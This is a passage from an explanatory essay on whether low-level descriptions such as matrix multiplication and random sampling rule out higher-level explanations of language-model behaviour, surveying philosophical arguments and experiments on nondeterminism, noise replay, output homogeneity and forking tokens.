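Hilary Putnam argued in 1973 that deducing what a system does from its smallest parts doesn't always explain it. His example, which Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* sets out and criticises, is a square peg slightly less than an inch across that goes through a one-inch square hole but not a one-inch round one. The geometric explanation is that the peg's diagonal, about 1.41 inches, is wider than the round hole, and both objects are rigid. In principle, a physicist could deduce the same result from the position of every particle. Putnam held that this wouldn't explain the result, because the deduction would hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The physicist would also need a new deduction for a steel peg, even though it gets stuck for the same reason.

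Lugg replies that one could insist that every deduction is an explanation. Putnam would then have shown only that some explanations are more revealing than others. Lugg also points out that a physicist can't deduce the peg's behaviour from the laws of particle physics alone, and also needs a description of how the particles are arranged.

In a language model, the weights are the arrangement. Nobody can deduce any word of a reply from the rules of matrix multiplication alone, but every word follows exactly once the weights, the prompt and the noise are added. Someone who agrees with Lugg may call that an explanation. But that explanation includes billions of specific numbers, so a person who knows only that the machine uses "logic and randomness" doesn't have it.

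The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description in 1982. The computational level covers what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A cash register and a child both find that 36 + 59 is 95. The register adds digit by digit and carries, while the child may add 60 and take away 1. They would then match at the computational level and differ at the other two.

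"It predicts the next token" is roughly a computational description, and "it multiplies matrices" is close to an implementational one. The exclusion claim concerns the algorithm, which neither phrase describes. Marr's levels also give enthusiasts reason for caution. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer commentaries on their earlier article about language models and linguistics. Two of these use Marr to warn that a model could match people's sentence-processing behaviour without going through the same steps.

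Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test based on compression for whether a higher-level description is more than a convenient way of talking. He printed six frames of 900 dots, all showing the same five black bars with different amounts of pseudo-random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, and on Dennett's criterion the frame contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than that. Suppose noise flips nine of the dots. It takes about 10 bits to specify the position of each one, so "five bars, except at these nine places" needs only about 100 bits. If noise flips a quarter of the dots, the best possible code still averages about 730 bits. If it flips half, the code needs all 900 bits, and no pattern remains by this criterion. A process that involves randomness can therefore still produce real patterns, up to a level of noise that can be calculated.

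Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three "on" neighbours will be on at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. In principle, a pattern of about 10¹³ cells can work as a general-purpose computer, which can run a chess program. An observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the grid's future, but one who recognised the chess program could look for White's best move instead. "It's just cells going on and off" would be true of this grid, but it wouldn't distinguish it from a grid that played no chess.

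Dennett's criterion for a real pattern is easier to meet than the criterion for a learned representation. He thought a pattern in behaviour could be real without any matching structure inside, just as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles without containing them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was stricter and held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. The criterion for a learned representation is closer to Fodor's, since the representation must be a pattern in the network's activity that the output depends on. A model's text could therefore contain many patterns that are real in Dennett's sense but that the network does not represent.

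### What made the difference to one word

Another idea is that a good explanation names whatever made a difference to the outcome. Stephen Yablo's standard example, from 1992, is a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, the explanation that fits is that the target was red. Saying it was scarlet seems too narrow, because she would have pecked at crimson too, and saying it was coloured is too broad, because she would have ignored blue. Yablo called a cause that fits in this way proportional to its effect.

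James Woodward counts something as a cause if intervening on it would change the effect. In a blog post, *Proportionality* (2021), he separates the two faults. He calls the fault in "some colour or other" falsity, because it implies a dependence that doesn't exist, and the fault in "scarlet" omission, because it leaves out dependences that do exist. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had objected that a narrow claim can still be true. If a function gives 6 for both 3 and 22, it is odd to deny that the input 3 caused the output 6. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a virtue that causal claims have in varying degrees.

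In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is", the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "not" 0.02. Suppose it writes "Canberra". The philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo note in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that Woodward says much less about systems that aren't deterministic. The Gumbel-max trick avoids this problem. Once the noise is written down as a list of numbers, the choice of word is deterministic, and one can change each ingredient while holding the others fixed.

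Chance does more to explain a model's unlikely words than its likely ones. A new random draw would usually give "Canberra" again, as it does 95 times in 100, so citing the particular draw to explain that word repeats the "scarlet" mistake. If the model had written "not", the draw would have been the main part of the explanation, because nearly every other draw would have given a different word.

The word depends on the weights, since replacing them all with random numbers would produce gibberish, but it doesn't depend on most of their detail. Renumbering the units in a layer and moving their connections with them would put millions of weights in new places and leave every output the same. Slight changes to the values would rarely matter either. "Canberra" leads "not" by about 3.9 in logits, and shifting that lead by a few hundredths would change the chosen word on very few draws.

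Suppose the middle layers hold one pattern for the country in the question and another for what the question asks about it. An experimenter who could set these patterns might get the following results.

| Change, with everything else held fixed | Next word |
|---|---|
| None | Canberra |
| Fresh noise | Canberra, 95 times in 100 |
| Units renumbered, with their connections | Canberra |
| Country pattern set to France | Paris |
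| Question pattern set to "largest city" | Sydney |

For a network like this, the proportional explanation of "Canberra" would be that the network represented the country as Australia and the question as one about capitals. The complete list of weights and noise would be too specific, like "scarlet". "Arithmetic followed by a draw" would be too general, like "some colour or other", because it would also describe a network with different weights that answered "Sydney".

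But the last two rows are invented. A real network might store "capital of Australia" as a single item, with no separate pattern for the country. There would then be no country pattern to set to France, and the proportional explanation would be different.

### What a next-token predictor is for

"It only predicts the next token" is already a step up from "it only crunches numbers". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why anyone should stop at that step. Their first argument concerns function, and has three premises:

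1. A thing's function is what its makers designed or optimised it to do.
2. The function can change if the makers start to optimise the thing for a new use.
3. Developers first optimise a language model to predict tokens, and later to answer questions, give advice and so on.

On this theory, a finished chatbot is more than a next-token predictor because later training adapts it for a new purpose. Play-Doh similarly began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever changed the formula for that purpose, so on the same theory it is still a product for displacing water. Lin adds that when a model runs inside a program with tools, its predicted tokens can serve as actions.

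The argument is valid, but its first premise is only one influential theory of function. Its conclusion is also modest, because what something is for doesn't determine how it works. Developers could optimise a model to answer questions and get one that does so by crude tricks.

Their second argument is that the low-level description leaves out useful explanations. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s, but not how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction can't explain why, because both models do it. The difference in training data does explain it, but the description "next-token predictor" doesn't include that data. Nor does the difference in data explain how a model answers a question that its data never contained.

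Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare this with the "gene's-eye view" in biology, on which genes are the only units of selection. Some genetic elements spread by copying themselves even though they disrupt the genome they belong to. To understand them, a biologist has to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the element. Similarly, they argue, token-by-token assembly explains how a sentence is produced but not how it is organised. They also say that models have learned such organisation, and cite attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one position draws on earlier ones, as a sign of this. This evidence is weaker, because attention makes information about earlier tokens available, but it takes experiments to find out what a network does with that information.

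### Trained on strings

A related argument comes from linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald call it the "String Statistics Strawman" and set it out in steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on surface strings of words.
3. Linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's work in 1957 that surface string statistics can't capture such a system.
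4. Therefore language models don't model language in this sense.

Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but its word pairs hardly ever occur. A simple Markov model has only the frequencies of short sequences, so it can't distinguish ungrammatical sentences from grammatical but rare ones.

Futrell and Mahowald accept every step before the conclusion for the sake of argument. The mistake is that "string statistics" changes meaning. In the second step it describes what a model learns from, but the conclusion follows only if it describes everything a model can represent. People learn language from sound, but that doesn't mean they represent only sounds.

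A tiny grammar shows that probabilities and structure can go together. With probability 0.7 it produces "ab". With probability 0.3 it produces "a", then a complete phrase from the same grammar, then "b". The string "ab" therefore has probability 0.7, "aabb" has 0.21 and "aaabbb" has 0.063. The grammar assigns probabilities to strings, and it is also hierarchical, since it nests phrases inside other phrases. A model that predicts each letter from only the previous two can't reproduce it, because both "ab", which is complete, and "aab", which needs another "b", end in the same two letters. The third step is true of models with this kind of limit, which language models need not have.

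Training on one token at a time doesn't rule out long-range structure either. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. It proves that if such a network is optimised for next-token prediction and then continues a real document for *k* tokens, no test of limited complexity that examines those *k* tokens can distinguish them from the real continuation. The required network size grows only as a power of *k*, whatever the length of the document. Like the equivalence theorem for energy-based models, this result concerns what successful optimisation achieves and leaves open what steps the resulting network uses.

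Futrell and Mahowald say that whether a given model has learned hierarchical structure is an empirical question, and they think the evidence is favourable. One of their examples shows that the training strings alone don't determine whether a model learns this structure. Recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a shortcut based on word order. Later researchers used the same dataset but changed the training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule.

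### Brains, and arguments that prove too much

Scott Alexander's February 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, part of the dispute over Piper's article, argues that prediction describes the process that shaped a model, and that people mistake it for a description of the model's inner workings. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. As a closer parallel, Alexander cites predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. A child might learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

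The argument is a reduction to absurdity. If being shaped by a goal meant doing nothing except pursue that goal, people would never do arithmetic, but they do. The argument needs only the example of evolution, so it holds even if predictive coding turns out to be wrong. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about parts, noting that brain activity consists of neurons firing, yet nobody takes this as proof that brains can't think.

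These comparisons show that the "just" argument fails for language models as well as people, because it would also imply that people don't reason. But they don't show that models and brains are alike. The comparisons rely on independent evidence that people reason, and they offer no such evidence for models. Rejecting the argument doesn't show that a model reasons, just as it doesn't show that a thermostat thinks. Alexander goes further when he says that a model's insides probably look like a "world-model", the same as the reader's. That claim needs separate support, and he cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude works out where a line of text will break.

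In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine when a low-level explanation makes a higher-level one unnecessary. They argue that the two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the low-level one must be better. They discuss whether people may attribute mental states to language models, and are much more cautious about consciousness than about beliefs or knowledge, but their reasoning also applies to abstraction and representation.

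It is hard to show that a low-level explanation of a model's output rules out a higher-level one. Most people accept that the same human action has both a neurological and a psychological explanation. Anyone who says that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning therefore has to say the same about neurons, or explain why models are different. Being trained to predict the next token doesn't obviously rule out reasoning either. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A model may fail to learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, but the training objective doesn't imply that it will.

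Sceptics usually defend their explanation as the simpler one, since it assumes fewer things. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that simplicity decides only between explanations that are otherwise equal. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts an object away, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the model must say where Sally will look. If a model answers correctly because it can track beliefs in general, it should also cope with quite different stories, whereas if it is matching surface patterns, small changes should cause it to fail. "It multiplies matrices" predicts neither result, because it is compatible with both hypotheses. The sceptic's substantive claim is that the model matches surface patterns, which experimenters can test.

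The low-level explanation is sometimes the better one. Training text is full of people's reports of their own experiences, which plausibly explains why a model produces such reports, whether or not it has any experiences. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues conclude only that the debunking arguments they examined don't rule out every mental state.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

John Searle, who introduced the Chinese room argument in 1980, stated the extra premise openly instead of relying on the word "just". In his story, a man who knows only English sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. The later, compact form of the argument has three premises: programs manipulate symbols by their form alone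 (syntax), minds have thoughts that are about something (semantics), and syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. The story is meant to support the third premise. From these premises, Searle concluded that running a program isn't sufficient for having a mind.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only a component and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Choi (2026) criticises both sides in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* for not defining understanding, which meant Searle could always answer that whatever the room had wasn't real understanding. Searle's final position was that understanding requires the causal powers of biological neurons.

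Choi looks at the rulebook instead. Someone can ask a Chinese speaker for any sum, such as 7,823 + 4,567. A finite book cannot list infinitely many sums, so a book that always gives the right answer must contain a general procedure for addition. Choi thinks this refutes Searle's third premise for any subject where one can specify correct answers. But the argument depends on defining meaning as an arrangement of functions that yields correct outputs, and Searle would reject that definition.

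Even so, the Chinese room gives little support to the exclusion claim, because Searle never denied that the rulebook could contain general rules. A person can agree with him that nobody in the room understands Chinese and still find in the book a method of addition and symbols for the quantities it adds. Researchers use probes and interventions to look for such methods and symbols in a network.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 octopus thought experiment is closer to how language models learn. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of the two. It manages the small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to use some sticks for defence, it has nothing useful to send because it has never come across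 bears or sticks. Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. In their view, text contains only the expressions, and nobody can learn a relation from one side of it, so a system trained on text alone can't learn meaning.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, change the story so that the octopus has also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read twenty years of web traffic. A sensible answer about sticks and bears then no longer seems far-fetched, though they concede that the octopus still couldn't recognise an actual bear. Their main objection is that the argument treats understanding as a single ability. When someone with a heavy load calls out "door!", a listener may be able to use the word in sentences, point to the door, realise that the person wants help, or open it. These are separate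 abilities, and text may be enough to learn the first. They add that if grasping intentions were the only test, a scripted program for booking restaurant tables would understand more than a model with near-human scores in reading comprehension.

One side of a relation can also reveal a good deal. A table of distances between towns determines the map, except for its orientation and whether it is mirrored. Somebody who had only the table could work out that one town lies between two others but couldn't find any of them. Bender and Koller are right that this person lacks a link to the places. The exclusion claim is stronger, since it implies that the person has no map either.

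The premise that models train only on text has weakened since 2020, because many now also train on pictures and human preferences. Kempt and Lavie take a position between Bender and Koller and their critics. They think the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but doesn't fit those that test and revise their own intermediate steps. In their view, these newer models do reason, but their reasoning is brittle because it isn't grounded in the world. Someone can therefore accept the point of the octopus story and still reject the exclusion claim's denial that models reason. How brittle the reasoning is will vary between model generations.

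### Block's machine

Good answers don't settle the dispute, because a system without representations could also give them. Ned Block described such a system in 1981. A large team of programmers spends years storing a sensible reply to every question that an examiner could ask at any point in a conversation. The machine, now known as Blockhead, looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It talks as well as an intelligent adult without working anything out. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers accept the lesson that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

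Nobody could store the full table, but real networks raise a milder form of the same problem, because a model could be a patchwork of memorised passages and shallow rules. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks memorised very large sets of examples with random labels, where there was no rule to learn. A model could answer one question by a general method and the next from memory, and the two answers would look equally good. Millière and Buckner therefore treat lookup as the default hypothesis, which evidence has to overturn.

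Wrong answers can also mislead us about what a model understands. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The surgeon is his mother. *Deflating Deflationism* describes models that kept giving this answer after the story was changed so that the mother died in the crash. The models might have been repeating a familiar answer with no grasp of the story, or they might have made the kind of mistake people make. People who know that Noah built the ark will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard, because they respond to the familiar pattern before using what they know.

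Philosophical argument can show that a system that does only arithmetic could still have representations, and Block's machine shows that a system could answer fluently without them. Such arguments can't settle whether a particular network has representations. Whether it has a separate pattern for the country in a question about capitals, for example, depends on its weights. To establish that it does, an experimenter has to locate the pattern, set it to France while holding the noise fixed, and see whether the next word is "Paris".

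## Experiments that remove, repeat or change the randomness

The prompt and the randomness together determine a model's reply, so an experimenter can remove the randomness, reuse it while changing something else, or vary it and see how much the reply changes. Removing it took some engineering in practice, although it sounds easiest because greedy decoding makes no random draws.

### Eighty texts at temperature zero

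*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test on Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. Temperature zero removes the random draws, so all the replies should have been identical. Instead, there were 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true, and the model must have scored them almost equally.

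The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. The errors in a real network are usually tiny, but when two logits are nearly equal, they can change which one is larger and so which token the model picks. That token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the replies diverge from there.

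The Thinking Machines researchers traced the variation in replies to the number of requests that the server processed together. To keep the graphics chip busy, the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions. A user's reply therefore depended slightly on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Many engineers had instead blamed timing, because the chip runs thousands of calculations in parallel and they thought a sum depended on which finished first. But the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. They also point out that a normal forward pass contains no step that depends on finishing order.

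The researchers rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the numbers are added in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test job on a smaller model.

So the model can write about Feynman without any randomness, and the fixed computation must be what makes its text a biography rather than gibberish. This was one prompt on one model, though greedy decoding is also routine in benchmark tests. The result doesn't show how the network arrives at "Queens", which it may have memorised.

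### The same noise in an altered model

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the random noise fixed and changed the model, to find out what a particular sentence would have been if a slightly different model had generated it.

To do this, the researchers had to recover the noise from a finished text. The text narrows down the noise but doesn't determine it exactly. Suppose the logits for A, B and C were 2, 1 and 0, and the model wrote B. B must then have had the largest total of logit and noise. The researchers draw a plausible value for that total, say 2.5, which puts B's noise at 1.5. They then draw noise for A and C that keeps their totals below 2.5. These noise values would have produced the original token, and the researchers can use them with another model.

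One of their alterations used MEMIT, a method that changes a limited set of weights to alter one stored fact. In one copy of GPT2-XL, an older model, they changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and in another they changed the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also compared Llama 3 8B with a version trained to follow instructions. For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue them, and replayed the same noise in the altered model. Hardly any of the sentences were about museums or koalas, so a perfectly precise edit would have left almost all the continuations unchanged. Even with MEMIT, the most precise method they tested, the texts differed by about 10 to 15%. In one example from the Llama pair, an Egyptian weightlifter in the original text became a squash player in the replayed one.

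When the text was about the Louvre, the edit worked only some of the time. Of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The original model wrote in one sentence that a Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308. With the same noise, the edited model wrote that Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108, so the change in founder came from the change in weights. Both sentences are false, but a pope is a plausible founder for something in Rome.

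The percentages need some caution because, once one token differs, the replayed noise is applied in a different context at every later position, and small differences accumulate. As Pona and colleagues objected, the noise is tied to tokens, not their meanings, so a large difference in the text needn't reflect a large change in what the model has stored.

In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues kept the same model and changed the prompt. They recovered the noise that would have led a Llama model to write a school student's summary, then prompted the model for a version that deserved a different mark and replayed the noise at reduced strength. With no extra training, replaying the noise raised the similarity to the student's text from 0.31 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. It did not help the model hit the requested mark.

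The noise can carry a student's wording because it was worked out from the student's text. The less probable a text is under the model, the more information the noise has to supply. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, the noise supplies about 0.07 bits when that word appears, compared with 5.6 bits for a word with a probability of 0.02. McNichols and colleagues note that student writing is improbable under an ordinary model, so the recovered noise holds much of what the model failed to predict. Noise from a random number generator carries no such information because it isn't derived from a student's text.

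### The same noise in two image networks

With image generators, experimenters can hold the starting grid of noise fixed. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of diffusion networks on photographs of celebrities' faces, with no pictures shared between the two networks in a pair. They varied the size of the training sets from 1 picture to 100,000 and started both networks in each pair from the same grid of noise.

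When trained on up to 100 pictures each, the networks reproduced those pictures, so the same noise produced images of two different people. With 1,000 pictures each, the outputs still resembled particular training pictures but were distorted. With 100,000 each, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble any picture in either training set.

With enough data, the two networks had learned almost the same set of faces and almost the same way of matching noise to them. The noise determines which of its possible faces a network produces, but if the noise alone determined the picture, the small networks would have agreed too. The large networks should have disagreed if they were recombining stored photographs, since they had none in common.

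*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) shows that the agreement is weaker in fine detail. In its experiment, pairs of separately trained networks removed noise from the same pictures. With 1,000 training images or fewer, the networks agreed on coarse structure when the noise was heavy, but their corrections had almost nothing in common when it was light. With 10,000 or more, the lowest agreement levelled off at about 0.55 to 0.60, where 1 means both networks changed the picture in the same direction.

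In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) give a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. They trained networks of two different designs on two separate sets of 30,000 small face pictures, and again the same noise gave similar faces. They then replaced the network with a formula that uses only the average picture and how pixels vary together, such as when a whole face is lighter or darker. Roughly speaking, if the noise is 1.5 standard deviations above average in the "lighter face" direction, the formula makes a face 1.5 standard deviations lighter than average. Two large sets of faces have nearly the same averages and spreads, so the formula gives nearly the same picture for both from the same noise. Its pictures also looked similar to those of the trained networks.

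When Wang and colleagues split the photographs so that the averages or spreads differed, the networks agreed much less. This supports their explanation, but the explanation is incomplete. Pictures closer to the formula's prediction were only slightly more consistent between networks (a correlation of 0.24), and the networks can use patterns that the formula can't. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the picture depends on learned statistics of faces, but weak evidence that a network represents anything as abstract as a nose or a smile.

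### How little variety chance produces

A chatbot asked the same open question repeatedly gives noticeably similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity in more than 70 language models. Each model gave 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. An embedding program turned each reply into a list of numbers. The researchers then compared the lists as vectors, with a score of 1 for two that point in the same direction.

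Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of replies to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a single model's replies was above 0.8, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Most replies to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

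Raising the temperature is a blunt remedy for this. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.97 at temperature 1. If one other token has the remaining 0.03, temperature 2 lowers the leading token only to 0.85. If that 0.03 is instead spread evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense there, the leading token falls below 0.02 and the model writes gibberish. Min-p sampling is meant to avoid this by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the leading token's. With min-p at temperature 2, Jiang and colleagues still found that 61% of pairs of replies scored above 0.8. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Max Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 write stories at different temperatures. Higher temperatures were associated with slightly more novelty and, more clearly, with less coherence.

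*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate the sameness, because replies to the same request share a topic, length and tone even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original replies passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

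Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models may be reproducing their sources accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

The two teams still agree that one idea dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of a fresh sample of 750 replies from 15 newer models, and the figure was 90.2% in the original team's replies. They also showed that the wording of the request matters. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the replies more than tripled. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The sampling settings were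 unchanged, so the extra variety came from a change in what the network computed.

### Asking for a random choice

A model can choose its words by random sampling and still give the same answer repeatedly. *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, a blog post by Smith from early 2026, describes asking five Claude models for random first names about 37,500 times in all. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the simplest request for a male name with "Marcus" 100 times out of 100. Smith suggests that the model might give that name a 40% probability, but the figure must be much higher. If it were below about 97%, a run of 100 would have less than a 5% chance of happening.

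Asking for diversity could make the answers less varied. Smith told the models to imagine every female name in history as a uniform distribution and to pick one at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned "Amara" all 105 times.

People are also poor at making up random coin flips, and switch between heads and tails too often. In *How Random Is Random?* (2024), Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 exaggerated nearly all the human biases they tested for, while the older GPT-3.5 was closer to random. Even with a perfectly fair random number generator, a model's simulated coin is fair only if the network gives "heads" and "tails" equal logits. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* reports that a range of models made nearly deterministic choices at non-zero temperatures, and warns that researchers who treat a model's answers as random samples of its beliefs may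 infer beliefs it doesn't have.

Randomness can also enter through the prompt. When Smith put random text in front of the request, the number of different names rose from 288 to nearly 800 in the best condition. Four common English words worked better than a string of random characters, although the string contains more randomness, and 64 characters worked slightly worse than 16. Smith attributes this to words having associations that the network can use, while a long string of nonsense is easy to ignore. In one condition, Opus 4.5 still answered "Marcus" 111 times out of 111, despite a different random string each time.

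Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) built this idea into training in *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*. They put a random string in front of each training example and a new one in front of each test. The tasks were simple puzzles with many valid answers, such as finding connected items in an abstract network, and answers scored well if they were valid, varied and new. Random strings at the input worked about as well as sampling at the output, and in some conditions better. The researchers suggest that sampling at the output makes a model prepare for many possible answers at once, because the first token hasn't been drawn yet, while randomness in the input lets it select one answer before it writes anything. The model has to learn to use the string this way, because the string has no meaning of its own.

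### Where one draw redirects an answer

The draws so far have mostly changed wording, but some change the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such draws in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They started with an answer that GPT-3.5 had written by greedy decoding. At each token position, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, had the model finish the answer 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question, so they analysed only 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

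One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Through the first 33 tokens, sampled continuations ended most often with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34, greedy decoding chose "Mia", and from then on continuations nearly always ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" completely changed the final answers. Removing chance therefore doesn't always give a model's most likely answer, because the most probable next token can lead away from it.

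Some forks were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket. The share of questions with a clear turning point ranged from 0% in a simple coin task to 63% in a task that involved joining the last letters of names. Bigelow and colleagues concluded that language models are often a single token away from a very different answer.

Their later paper, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), qualifies this result. With only 30 samples, an answer whose true share is 50% can easily come out between 32% and 68%, so a graph of the final answers will jump about even if nothing has changed. *Forking Fast* used 200 samples at each step for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for two of them, with two 8-billion-weight models. Most of the jumps disappeared, leaving nearly smooth graphs with sudden changes at a few forks. The remaining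 scatter shrank as samples were added, at the rate expected of ordinary sampling error.

Training results also suggest that a minority of tokens matter most. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), researchers trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning but adjusted the weights using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model's probability was most evenly spread. Scores on six reasoning benchmarks didn't fall, and some rose. But high entropy doesn't guarantee a fork. In the Feynman test, "Queens" and "New York City" were almost equally likely, and either led to a true sentence.

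If two runs of the actress question disagree, the draw at one token may fully explain why, but it doesn't explain why the candidates were two actresses who share a birthday. A uniform draw from 100,000 tokens would almost never produce either name. The network had narrowed the choice to a few plausible names before the draw, and how it did so depends on its weights.

### Is unrepeatable behaviour a strength?

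Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, give chance a much larger role. They work in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. They start from a common criticism of AI, that an ordinary program can be stopped, copied and rerun exactly, so nothing is at stake for it, whereas a living thing gets only one run. They also hold that if everything a system does is fixed in advance, meaning can't affect what it does. But they argue that large language models don't produce the same output again even at fixed settings, because tiny rounding differences grow as they pass through the network. This makes each conversation "mortal", because nobody can run it again, and they suggest that the models' surprising abilities may arise from this indeterminacy.

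They explain the indeterminacy with the timing theory, which the Thinking Machines test contradicts for ordinary use. Their evidence that indeterminacy helps is mostly that it appeared at about the same time as better performance. Larger models would show both anyway, since they are more capable and run on more hardware in parallel.

Karelin and colleagues propose a fair test: randomness had no constructive role if someone can remove it without affecting the system's behaviour. The randomness in Qwen3-235B nearly fails this test, because after the fix the model still wrote about Feynman and lost only the variation between runs. A proper version would compare scores on many tasks with and without the fix. An experiment by Thinking Machines provides some evidence from training. When it trained a model by reinforcement learning, small numerical mismatches between the software that wrote the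 answers and the software that adjusted the weights made the reward collapse partway through. Training ran smoothly once the two matched exactly, and also when the researchers left the mismatch in place but corrected for it statistically, so the low-level discrepancies in that experiment were not a source of ability.

Karelin and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if it is only that variety helps. Reinforcement learning needs variety because if every sampled answer to a question were the same, all would get the same score and there would be nothing to reinforce. But a generator with a fixed seed provides that variety just as well, so training doesn't need answers that are impossible to reproduce.

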